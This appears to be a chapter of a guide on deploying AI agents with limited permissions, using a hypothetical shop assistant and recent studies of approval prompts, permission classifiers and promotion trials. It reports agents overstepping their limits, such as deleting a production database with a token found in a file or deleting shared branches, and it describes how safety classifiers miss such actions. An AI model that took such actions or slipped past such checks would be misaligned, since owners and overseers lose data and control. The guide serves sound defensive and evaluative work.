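In July 2025, OpenAI applied this reasoning to ChatGPT agent. Its internal rules require extra safeguards once a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which it defines as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent had reached this level but applied the safeguards anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing prompts that might be intended to help make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. One OpenAI employee said that releasing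 the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5, the same way.

NTI's *Risky Business* praises the decision as the kind of precaution biosecurity needs. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the safeguards came too early, but it could equally mean that they should have come earlier, with o3. The scores alone don't show which reading is right, because the dispute is about how much doubt a developer should tolerate.

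Anthropic made a similar choice in May 2025, when it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic says its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require these protections. A low enough result led to lighter safeguards, so this kind of precaution needn't mean restricting every model as heavily as possible. Anthropic admits that the ASL-3 measures may occasionally block legitimate questions.

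Safeguards also take time to build, so developers have a practical reason to start early. The Frontier Model Forum says that some organisations use risk forecasts to plan them. A developer that waits for proof may have to choose between delaying a release and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

### When unequal costs make over-mitigation reasonable

Let q be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, H the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C what they cost in blocked requests and other losses. The safeguards are worth keeping if qH exceeds C, or

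q > C / H

Suppose a developer's safeguards wrongly block 10,000 harmless requests a month, each costing users $2, so the total cost, C, is $240,000 a year. Suppose also that, if the model has the ability, the safeguards remove a 1-in-200 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, so the expected harm they prevent, H, is $50 million a year. The developer should then keep the safeguards unless q, the probability that the model has the ability, is below 0.48%. These figures are invented, and real estimates of H would vary enormously.

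A negative test may not bring q down that far. Say the developer thought before testing that there was a 20% chance of the dangerous ability, and the test would miss it 30% of the time. After a negative result, q is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

There is a 93% chance that the model lacks the ability the safeguards are meant to contain, but the developer should still keep them. Dropping them would be justified only if q, the probability that the model has the ability, were below 0.48%. To get q that low, the developer would need a test that missed the ability no more than about 2% of the time. For a much weaker model, q might be below 0.48% even before testing.

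The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for the assistant that books meeting rooms. If each approval takes a dollar of the manager's time and each wrong booking costs $20 to sort out, approvals save money only if the assistant gets more than 5% of bookings wrong. After 300 varied test bookings without a mistake, the error rate is very probably below 1%. At that rate, approvals cost at least five times what they save, and a wrong booking can't cause a disaster that would change the calculation.

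Precaution is harder to justify when safeguards prevent less harm than they appear to. Cisco Talos points out that attackers can turn to open models with fewer restrictions. If those models are equally capable, H is small. C can also include serious harm. If a safeguard stops a hospital's security staff from analysing an attack in progress, C is far more than $2. Both problems are worse in cybersecurity than in the garden shop's case, where a customer who gets no answer about greenfly can read the label on the bottle.

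Making H very large without evidence is also dangerous, because a big enough imagined disaster will justify any restriction. A developer that keeps safeguards as a precaution should therefore publish its estimate of q and name the test result that would lead it to relax those safeguards.

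## Choosing what to restrict: tools, credentials and approval

Once the shop knows which jobs its assistant does reliably, it can restrict the others in seven ways. From most to least binding, it can remove a tool, split it into narrower ones, limit the credential it uses, make its actions reversible, have the assistant work on a copy, require approval, or instruct the model. Removing a tool works even if the model ignores its instructions. The shop should start at the top of this list and move down only when a restriction would block work that the assistant has shown it can do.

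### Removing a tool

If the shop removes the customer-records tool, a misread message, a failed order lookup or an attack can no longer lead the assistant to delete 40,000 customer records. But the assistant can't leave notes for staff either. The shop must also withdraw the administrator's key, because removing the tool is not enough if the assistant can still reach the credential. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database with a token it found in a file.

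Shortening the tool list reduces unneeded calls most when the list contains only the tools the request requires. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in eight domains, such as banking and healthcare, and recorded the smallest set of tools that would answer each request. A request for an account balance needs one call, for example, but a model may also fetch the transaction history and card details. Depending on the model, the number of tools called was on average 1.18 to 2.39 times the number in the smallest set. When the prompt listed exactly the tools in that set, the ratio averaged 0.96, and the models still called 95% of the tools they needed. When the researchers added unneeded tools to the list, the models called them roughly in proportion to how many there were.

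Exact lists are hard to write because the deployer has to know what a request needs before the assistant has read it. The shop's list must include the refund tool even though most customers only want to know where their parcel is. The shop could ask customers to choose a topic first, and give the assistant only the order lookup for delivery questions. Customers who choose the wrong topic would then have to wait while the shop transfers them.

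Removing a dangerous tool from a very long list prevents the damage that tool could do, but the model will probably make about as many unneeded calls with the tools that remain. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, the ratio was 1.97 with 24 tools and 2.00 with 36.

Some unneeded tool calls are welcome. People who reviewed 340 of them judged 11.8% wanted and 71.2% unwanted. The wanted share rose to 15.6% when the request was vague. For example, a customer who writes "there's a problem with my order" may be glad that the assistant also looked up the refund status.

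### Splitting a tool into narrower ones

A narrower tool can keep the useful part of a broad one. The shop could replace the customer-records tool with one that only adds a note to the current customer's record, and the email tool with one that takes the address from the ticket and has no field for another recipient. The assistant then can't send one customer's details to another by mistyping an address. The shop pays for the programming, and a customer who wants her receipt sent to her accountant has to ask a clerk.

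A deployer who can't rewrite a tool can put a program between the assistant and the tool to narrow each request and remove sensitive fields from each reply. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a simplified version of such a program that their employer, Redpanda, uses. They ran four models on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems firms use to track work. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

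In the main comparison, the program cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but this overstates the loss of legitimate work. When Millstone and colleagues counted only useful work done without a leak or a forbidden change, the rate was about 22 percentage points higher with the program. Many of the requests that agents fulfilled without it must have involved a violation. The tests included attackers who adapted to the agent's replies, so a shop with ordinary customers should expect fewer failures even without the program. In four answers, an agent still worked out an exact value that the program had kept from it.

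### Limiting the credential

A limit on the credential applies to every tool and program that uses it. Suppose the refund tool uses a payment account that can pay at most £50, and only to the card the customer paid with. If a developer introduces a bug into the refund tool, or the assistant finds another way to send a payment request, the payment system still refuses a £500 payment. The order lookup could run with the permissions of the customer in the conversation. Developers then have more accounts to manage, and some services don't offer a credential narrow enough for the job, as Crane found at Railway.

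A deployer can go further and authorise each call separately. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a program that checks every call and, if the rules allow it, issues a token for that action alone. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already hold permission to check the balance, and the program rejects a recipient who appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read. At the shop, similar rules could require the assistant to look up an order before refunding it, but they wouldn't detect that it had misread the returns policy.

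Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their program against attacks and on clean tasks, which contain no attack. The table gives the net number of clean tasks lost, calculated from their percentages.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the program | Fall in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 3.1 points (3 of 97 tasks) |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 7.2 points (7 of 97) |
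| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% and 8.6% | 11.7 points (6 of 51) |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% and 0% | 5.9 points (3 of 51) |

Each condition ran only once, so chance may explain part of these small losses. But the shop could afford a loss of 7.2 points. Using its illustrative figures, 72 fewer successes per 1,000 tickets would cost $216, if the blocked tickets reached a clerk before any harm was done. The program would pay for itself if it prevented slightly more than one $400 loss in every 2,000 tickets.

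Rules that are too tight block legitimate work and don't necessarily stop more attacks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared their program, AGENTCAP, with Progent, which has the model write rules for each task. Progent's rules often allowed only the values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls. GPT-4o completed 68.0% of the clean AgentDojo tasks with Progent and 78.4% with AGENTCAP, which also let fewer attacks through. However, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran this comparison themselves and wrote AGENTCAP's rules by hand for each domain. A small shop may not have anyone who can write such rules well.

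### Making actions reversible and working on a copy

When an action is reversible, the shop can undo the assistant's mistake. The shop could hold refunds until the evening, so that a clerk can cancel a wrong one, and move deleted records to a bin that the assistant can't empty. If these measures halved the average loss from a harmful failure, the success rate required for write access would fall from 93.5% to about 88.5%. Neither measure would help if the assistant disclosed an address. Customers would also wait longer for their refunds, and the delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

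If the assistant works on a copy, its changes don't reach the live system until somebody releases them. Suppose the shop wants the assistant to merge duplicate customer records. It could merge them in a copy of the database, and a clerk could inspect the differences before applying them.

In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of coding agents, the researchers' own software rolls back a blocked command and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else. YoloFS, another system in the study, blocks nothing, but after every command it shows the agent a summary of the changes and lets the agent inspect and revert them before the user receives the result.

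A copy also goes out of date. If a customer changes her address while the assistant is merging records, replacing the live database with the copy would restore the old address, so the shop should apply only the changes the assistant made. The copy must also be separate from the original, with no links back to it. Such links caused one developer to lose 48,218 files. Copies don't help with payments and emails, which take effect only when they leave the shop.

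### Approval by a person

An *approval prompt* asks a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. In principle it can stop any mistake, including a misapplied returns policy that no permission setting would catch. It takes staff time, and it works only if the person notices the mistake and the software enforces the refusal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) contrasts an effective gate with an advisory review, which can record a rejection and still let the action go ahead.

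The approval must also apply to exactly what the person saw. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the software holds the request where the agent can't reach it, and refuses it if nobody decides in time. Approval releases only that request, so a clerk who approves an £80 refund can't accidentally release one for £800.

The largest test of whether people notice dangerous requests comes from Anthropic. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

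| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 89% of them. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session. In the table, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding an inattentive person to the classifier probably gains little.

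Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. An engineer whose live database was at risk would probably read the commands more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, even though a person who refused everything would have scored 100%.

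Evidence from real use also favors the classifier, but it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

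These results matter to the shop because drafting also depends on clerks' attention. The shop's figure of $1,500 per 1,000 tickets holds only if clerks catch every harmful draft. At an 80% success rate, ten drafts in 1,000 would each cost $400 if released. If clerks stopped only 13.6% of them, the shop would lose about $1,960 with drafting, more than the $1,600 it would lose with write access. To break even, clerks would have to stop 62.5% of the harmful drafts.

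Asking for approval less often may help. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The rejections show that users still read some of what they are asked to approve. The gap doesn't measure how much better they are at spotting danger in plans, because a plan is easier to object to and rejecting one may only mean that the user wants something different. The shop could let the payment system enforce the £50 limit on small refunds and ask a clerk only about larger ones, showing the order, the warehouse's record of the return and the relevant rule together.

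The shop should also test its clerks. Over several weeks, it could mix 100 wrong refunds into the drafts, with safeguards so that none can be paid, and count how many the clerks refuse. If they refuse 60, their true refusal rate for wrong refunds is probably between 50% and 69%. The shop should count the correct drafts they refuse as well.

### Approval by a classifier

The classifier is part of a setting called auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code allows reading, searching and edits to files inside the project without a check, the edits because a programmer can review and undo them. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower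 one reconsiders it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

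Auto mode did much worse in an independent test, where it missed 81.0% of the over-broad actions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for operations work and checked 253 state-changing actions against a record of what each user had authorised. The counts below are consistent with the published percentages.

| | Over-broad actions | Acceptable actions |
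|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 42 |
| Allowed by the classifier | 64 | 47 |
| Blocked by the classifier | 27 | 22 |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and don't see the results as contradictory. Their prompts made the user's goal clear but deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go to reach it. In a similar example from Anthropic, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, but the agent deletes the shared ones. The 1,053 testers saw plainly dangerous commands, which are much easier to judge.

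Ji and colleagues also counted the file edits that skip the classifier. When the usual command for a cleanup job was unavailable, agents tended to edit the files that record the system's state, and auto mode missed 92.9% of over-broad actions in those tasks. But the skipped edits explain only a small part of the gap, because the classifier still missed 70.3% of the over-broad actions it checked.

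The classifier's false alarms are more worrying. It blocked 29.7% of the over-broad actions it checked and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so its decisions on these tasks were no better than chance. Since the test in April 2026, Anthropic has given the classifier more context about the systems it protects, which helped cut its miss rate on one collection of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. However, attacks are a different problem from honest requests with unclear limits.

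Neither study measured how well people judge ambiguous actions, so the 81% is not evidence that a person would do better. For plainly dangerous commands, the classifier seems clearly better than a person clicking through prompts. For ambiguous ones, the shop should remove the ambiguity with a fixed limit, such as the £50 cap, because neither kind of approval has been shown to work on them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

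According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions in the terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. A project's settings files can't switch on auto mode or turn off the checks. This restriction is a sensible precaution for any deployer, because an assistant that can edit the file containing its approval rules can remove them.

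### Instructing the model

An instruction takes almost no effort to add and can influence choices that permissions leave open. For example, if an assistant is authorized to use both a narrow tool and a broad one, the choice between them is left to the model.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 544 tasks of ToolPrivBench, adding a note to each tool's description that gave its class of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The notes reduced premature use of broad tools, meaning use before the model had tried every narrow one, by up to 19.3 percentage points, with the largest improvement in Qwen3.5-397B. Control notes about response times did not reduce premature use in any model.

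| What Qwen3.5-397B received | Used a broad tool prematurely | Used a broad tool at any point | Finished without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to prefer low privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Notes and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes alone mostly delayed the model's use of broad tools. In one task, the model tried all three narrow tools, got a temporary error from each, and then used a broad one instead of retrying. The instruction also told the model to retry at the same level of privilege, which probably explains why it helped more. Even with both the notes and the instruction, this model used a broad tool in 39.3% of tasks.

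Five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the tasks without a broad tool, even in their best condition. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2% when it saw the notes, largely because it began calling tools that didn't exist. The response-time notes also lowered that rate by 14 points, so a deployer should rerun its ordinary tests after any change to the tool descriptions. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using the notes alongside enforced limits, not instead of them.

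A model can also check its own plan. In SelfAudit, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the model justifies each planned tool call using the user's words and drops any call it can't justify. They tested it with four models on requests of moderate or low precision.

| Method | Tools called, relative to the smallest sufficient set | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| No self-check | 2.28 | 0.94 |
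| Justify the calls only | 2.42 | 0.96 |
| Drop unneeded calls only | 1.74 | 0.91 |
| Justify, then drop | 1.68 | 0.89 |

Asking the models for reasons made the results slightly worse, because they treated a reason as permission. Nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tool calls. The full method reduced unneeded access to personal data by 43%, but Zhang and colleagues' measure of task completion fell from 0.94 to 0.89. That measure records only whether the model called the needed tools, not whether it used them correctly or answered the customer, so the effect on finished work could be larger or smaller.

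Instructions can also be too strict. If the shop tells its assistant never to discuss other people's orders, the assistant may refuse to help a customer track a present she sent to her sister. The shop should count such refusals along with the broken rules.

### Testing in both directions

For each restriction, the shop should test an action that must fail and one that must still work. If it tests only the forbidden action, a completely broken refund tool will pass. Jarmak similarly tests an agent's limits in both directions and accepts a configuration only if every check succeeds. The shop should run these tests on a copy of its systems, with a test account for payments.

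| Restriction at the shop | Must fail | Must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the customer-records tool and its key | Deleting a test customer by any route, including the old key | Answering a delivery question |
| Split off a tool that only adds notes | Adding a note to another customer's record | Adding a note to the current customer's record |
| Cap the payment account at £50 | Refunding £50.01, or £30 to a different card | Refunding £50 to the original card |
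| Hold refunds until evening | Paying a refund that a clerk has cancelled | Paying the other refunds on time |
| Merge duplicates on a copy | Changing a live record before a clerk releases the change | Applying the released change without undoing newer ones |
| Require approval above £50 | Paying £80 after a refusal, or £800 after approval of £80 | Paying £80 after approval |
| Instruct the model to use the order lookup first | Choosing a broader tool (count how often) | Retrying after a temporary error and finishing the ticket |

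A payment account capped at £50 can't pay the £80 refund even after a clerk has approved it, so the refund needs a separate account. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a similar conflict in the rules for their customer-service example. One rule set a condition for deleting a customer that another rule made impossible to meet, so no agent could use the deletion tool. A test that tried only forbidden deletions would have passed without revealing the conflict.

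The shop should also check for changes it didn't ask for. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, compares the whole state of the system before and after each task, which reveals any unrelated records the agent altered or deleted. If the shop runs this comparison on a £30 refund for a test order, the only differences should be the payment, the order's status and the log entry.

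## Widening and withdrawing access over time

The shop based its restrictions on what it knew about its assistant at the time. As clerks work through the assistant's drafts, the shop learns more and may find some restrictions too tight. *Promotion* means giving an assistant broader access after it achieves a test result that the deployer wrote down beforehand. Without a written target, a busy shop will probably widen access because nothing has gone wrong lately or because the queue is long.

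### One permission at a time

The assistant starts by reading orders and drafting replies, refunds and address changes for clerks. For each further permission, the shop sets a required success rate (given by the threshold formula), the highest rate of harmful failures it will accept, and the number of real tickets in the trial.

Drafting can serve as the trial, because the assistant handles real tickets while a clerk still controls what happens. On trial tickets, the clerk should decide what to do before seeing the draft. A clerk who reads the draft first will tend to agree with it, and the assistant will look better than it is.

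If the assistant passes, the shop grants one permission, such as refunds of up to £50 to the original card, and changes nothing else. If the shop allowed refunds and address changes in the same week and complaints rose, it would struggle to tell which permission had caused the rise. The shop should also test each new tool together with the assistant's existing ones, since tools that are harmless separately can do damage in combination.

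No test result should earn the assistant access that its job doesn't require, such as the power to delete customer records.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the assistant handles n tickets without a harmful failure. If its true rate of harmful failures is r, and the tickets are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

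r = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small.

After 300 clean tickets, the upper bound on the harmful failure rate is 1%, or 10 harmful failures per 1,000 tickets. In the shop's illustrative figures, the 80% assistant fails harmfully at exactly that rate, which costs $4,000 per 1,000 tickets and leaves the shop with a net loss of $1,600. A run of 300 clean tickets is therefore only just enough to rule out an assistant that the shop already knows it shouldn't promote.

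The shop can calculate the highest rate of harmful failures it can accept. At a 97% success rate, write access brings in $2.91 per ticket before losses, which is $1.41 more than the $1.50 from drafting. Each harmful failure costs $400, so write access is better only if harmful failures occur on fewer than 0.35% of tickets.

| Highest acceptable rate of harmful failures | Trials needed with no harmful failure | Trials needed if one is allowed | Time for a clean trial at 1,000 tickets a month |
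|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 9 days |
| 0.35% | 850 | 1,350 | 26 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 3 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 2½ years |

Keeping a good assistant on drafting during an 850-ticket trial costs the shop about $690 in forgone gains, far less than the $3,100 per 1,000 tickets it would lose by promoting the 80% assistant. But a good assistant may well fail the trial. The 97% assistant does harm on 0.15% of tickets, so it has only a 28% chance of finishing without a harmful failure.

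Limiting the damage an assistant can do makes the trial much easier to pass. If a cap on refunds reduced the average cost of a harmful failure to $40, the shop could accept a harmful failure rate of 3.5%, and about 85 clean tickets would be enough. The 97% assistant would pass that trial 88% of the time. The shop would get most of the benefit of promotion within a few days, and clerks would still handle the large refunds.

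The bound also assumes that checkers notice every harmful failure. If they catch only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sn). For 300 tickets, catching 60% of failures would raise the bound from 1% to 1.7%. Catching only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, would raise it to 7.4%. Similar tickets also weaken the evidence, because 300 requests to return the same faulty hose may test little more than one decision.

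Finally, the shop has to fix the length of the trial in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure and promotes the assistant after the first clean run of 300 tickets, any assistant will eventually pass. One with a 1% rate of harmful failures would need about 1,900 tickets on average, or two months' work.

### Failures too rare for a trial to find

Pan and colleagues point out that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning most are benign but a few are catastrophic. A trial on ordinary tickets mainly measures the benign ones. To learn about the catastrophic ones, they recommend *accelerated testing*, which reliability engineers use to provoke rare failures. A tester can run many more tasks than normal use would produce, feed the system corrupted or hostile inputs, or introduce faults into its tools.

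The shop could use this approach for orders that two customers paid for jointly, which make up one ticket in 500. A random trial would need about 150,000 tickets to include 300 of them, but the shop can write 300 varied examples in a few days. If the assistant handles all of them without harm, it probably causes harm on fewer than 1% of joint orders, which would be at most one ticket in 50,000 overall. The shop can calculate this because it knows how common joint orders are. It doesn't know how often a database fault will coincide with an ambiguous request, so it can test whether the assistant stops safely when that happens, but the test won't show how often it will happen.

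The shop has to limit the damage from failures that nobody has thought of. A cap of £50 per refund isn't enough, because an assistant caught in a loop could pay £50 a thousand times. If the payment system also caps total refunds at £500 a day, refunds can't cost the shop more than £500 in a day, whatever the assistant does. No realistic number of error-free trials could give the shop the same assurance.

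### When to withdraw access

An assistant's clean record is evidence about the version that produced it. Pan and colleagues therefore advise deployers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. For systems that learn from their own experience, they likewise treat each update the system retains as a repair that needs new testing.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), lists changes that should normally invalidate the evidence for an agent. These include a new kind of work, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, new routes for delegation, and a new model or harness that could alter tested behaviour. In both of the draft's worked examples, the evidence also expires after one month, even if nothing has changed.

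If the shop switched to a new model, it would return every permission to drafting. If the refund tool changed, the shop would withdraw only the permission to issue refunds, provided that no other task depends on that tool. The shop should withdraw a permission by disabling the credential, since an assistant that has only been told to stop using a tool can still use it.

Monthly expiry would be awkward for a shop that needs 26 days to complete an 850-ticket trial, because the assistant would be on trial for most of each month. The shop can shorten the process by saving its trial tickets and rerunning them overnight on a copy of the system, then running a brief trial on live ones. It should keep some saved tickets away from whoever adjusts the prompt, because if an engineer edits the prompt until all 850 pass, the clean run no longer supports the 3/n bound.

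The right response to a harmful failure depends on its severity. If the assistant reveals a customer's address to a stranger, the shop should withdraw the permission immediately and find out how it happened. Withdrawing access after every ordinary wrong refund would be too strict. At 1,000 tickets a month, the 97% assistant makes 1.5 harmful errors on average, so the shop would withdraw its access in 78% of months, even though the shop still earns more with write access than with drafting.

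A count works better for these errors. Suppose the shop withdraws refund access after the fifth harmful error in a month. The 97% assistant would reach five in about 2% of months. If its rate of harmful errors rose to 1%, it would reach five in 97% of months. These figures assume the shop finds every error, so clerks need to keep checking a sample after promotion.

Withdrawing access also requires someone else who can do the work. If the shop has let its clerks leave because the assistant pays the refunds, it will be tempted to ignore the fifth error. Before widening the assistant's access, the shop should know who would handle a week of refunds by hand.

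### Reliability profiles for banks

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production, much as an aircraft system needs certification before it enters service. They want stricter requirements for more autonomous agents, because nobody catches an agent's mistakes when its output is the final action. They don't propose specific minimums, which would differ between a shop and a hospital.

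Hsu and colleagues develop the idea into a document called an *Agent Reliability Profile*. Its lead author is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the US regulator of national banks. A profile records a claim that one deployed agent works reliably within a stated boundary, written as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

A claim about an AI deployment is specific to that deployment, its level of autonomy, its setting (including the task, data, customers and jurisdiction), the types of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. Changing any of these produces a different claim, which needs its own evidence.

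Autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits and nobody approves its actions as they happen. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent does the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. Actions fall into twelve classes, from reading data (A1) to creating other agents (A12), ordered by how hard they are to reverse and how much they extend the agent's power. An immediate refund would be in A9 (moving funds). Holding refunds until the evening would arguably put them in A8, which covers transactions with a cancellation window.

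The classification depends on what people actually do. If the approval log shows staff accepting everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify a supposed T2 agent as T3. The shop's assistant could therefore become more autonomous without any change to its settings if its clerks got bored and stopped checking its proposals. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long approvals take, how often staff edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch errors planted as a test. They also argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested way of stopping safely may be less risky than a T3 agent that relies on an inattentive person.

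A profile includes *floors*, conditions that the agent must meet however good its average results are. For an agent that investigates possible financial crime, one floor is that it must not invent facts in the reports it drafts. The profile also records how strong the evidence is. At Level 1, the bank describes its own agent without running it. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. If the evidence for autonomy, setting, actions and controls is at different levels, the profile's headline level is the lowest of them.

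This proposal comes closest to a rule that ties permissions to measured results, but it doesn't set the required results. The worked examples require an agent to recognise the limits of its assigned work at a rate "above the mandatory threshold", without giving the threshold. Hsu and colleagues leave for future research how often to repeat a test when errors could be serious. The number of repetitions matters a great deal for a floor such as "no invented facts", because an agent that passes in 30 reports could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%. They haven't yet shown that banks can produce profiles at reasonable cost, or that a good profile predicts fewer incidents. Their plan includes points at which to stop if the profiles prove too expensive or don't help anyone decide.

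### Scoring each action

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose deciding on autonomy one action at a time. A language model, with help from people where needed, rates an action's risk from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy and reversibility, in each relevant context. The overall score is a weighted average, scaled to run from 0 to 100:

γ = 100 × Σ_d u_d (Σ_c p_{c|d} s_{c,d}) / Σ_d u_d

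Here s_{c,d} is the risk on dimension d in context c, u_d is the weight of the dimension, and p_{c|d} is the weight of the context within that dimension. In their sample settings, the software approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and sends those with higher scores to a person. In their one example, an agent is about to submit a user's personal details to an untrusted website. The action scores 58, so the agent first confirms the email address with the user and verifies the user's identity.

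An average risk score can hide one severe risk. Suppose an action scores 1 for irreversibility and 0.1 on nine other dimensions, all with equal weight. Its overall score is 19, and the sample settings would approve it automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra also provide a measure of how concentrated the risk is. Here it would be 54 out of 100, which should prompt a closer look. A deployer who adopts the scheme should let that measure, or a fixed rule about irreversible actions, override the average.

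The paper's scheme lets software replace human checks with automatic approval "when sufficient reliability is established", but the paper doesn't define "sufficient". In its example, if a user consistently approves sign-ups, later low-risk ones can go ahead automatically. But a run of approvals may show only that the user clicks "yes" to everything. A record of correct outcomes would be better evidence. The paper reports no trial of whether the scores predict harm.

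### What developers do

Few of the IBM developers Lee and colleagues interviewed describe anything this formal. One set a minimum for an IT agent: "if it goes below 80%, that means the agent is actively harming your system". With the shop's illustrative values for success and drafting, 80% would be the right threshold if the average failure cost $4.50, which is low for an agent that changes IT systems. The developer designed the agent's actions to be reversible, which makes 80% easier to defend, but acknowledged that some were not.

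Ten of the 35 developers struggled to assess their agents' risks at all. One, who was building a legal and compliance agent, said there was almost no way to confirm that an answer was correct. Another couldn't get enough examples specific to the client's field. Neither could run even a 300-ticket trial with known answers. Developers in this position more often restricted what the agent could do. Some added human approval, and one replaced a flexible agent with a fixed sequence of steps. These interviews cover one company and rely on the developers' own accounts, but they suggest that developers often lack reliable answers to test their agents against, which better statistics alone wouldn't provide.

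### Laws and official guidance

The official texts below call for testing, oversight and limits on access, but none seems to set a level of measured performance that an agent must reach before it gets more access.

The EU AI Act comes closest to binding law on the subject. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 15 requires such a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires providers to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. A deployer could combine the two by allowing less supervision where the declared accuracy is higher, but the Act doesn't require this or specify what accuracy is enough. Hsu and colleagues note that the Act requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy.

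Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so an assistant that answers questions about garden supplies is probably outside them. They also don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

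In the United States, NIST's risk management framework is voluntary and has no pass mark. Hsu and colleagues write that NIST's newer work on agents prioritizes security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability. This should help a system establish which agent is calling and on whose authority, which is separate from how well the agent does its job. Pan and colleagues describe another NIST draft with four stages of evaluation, from stating the objectives to questioning the evidence. A deployer could use it to design a promotion trial. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk.

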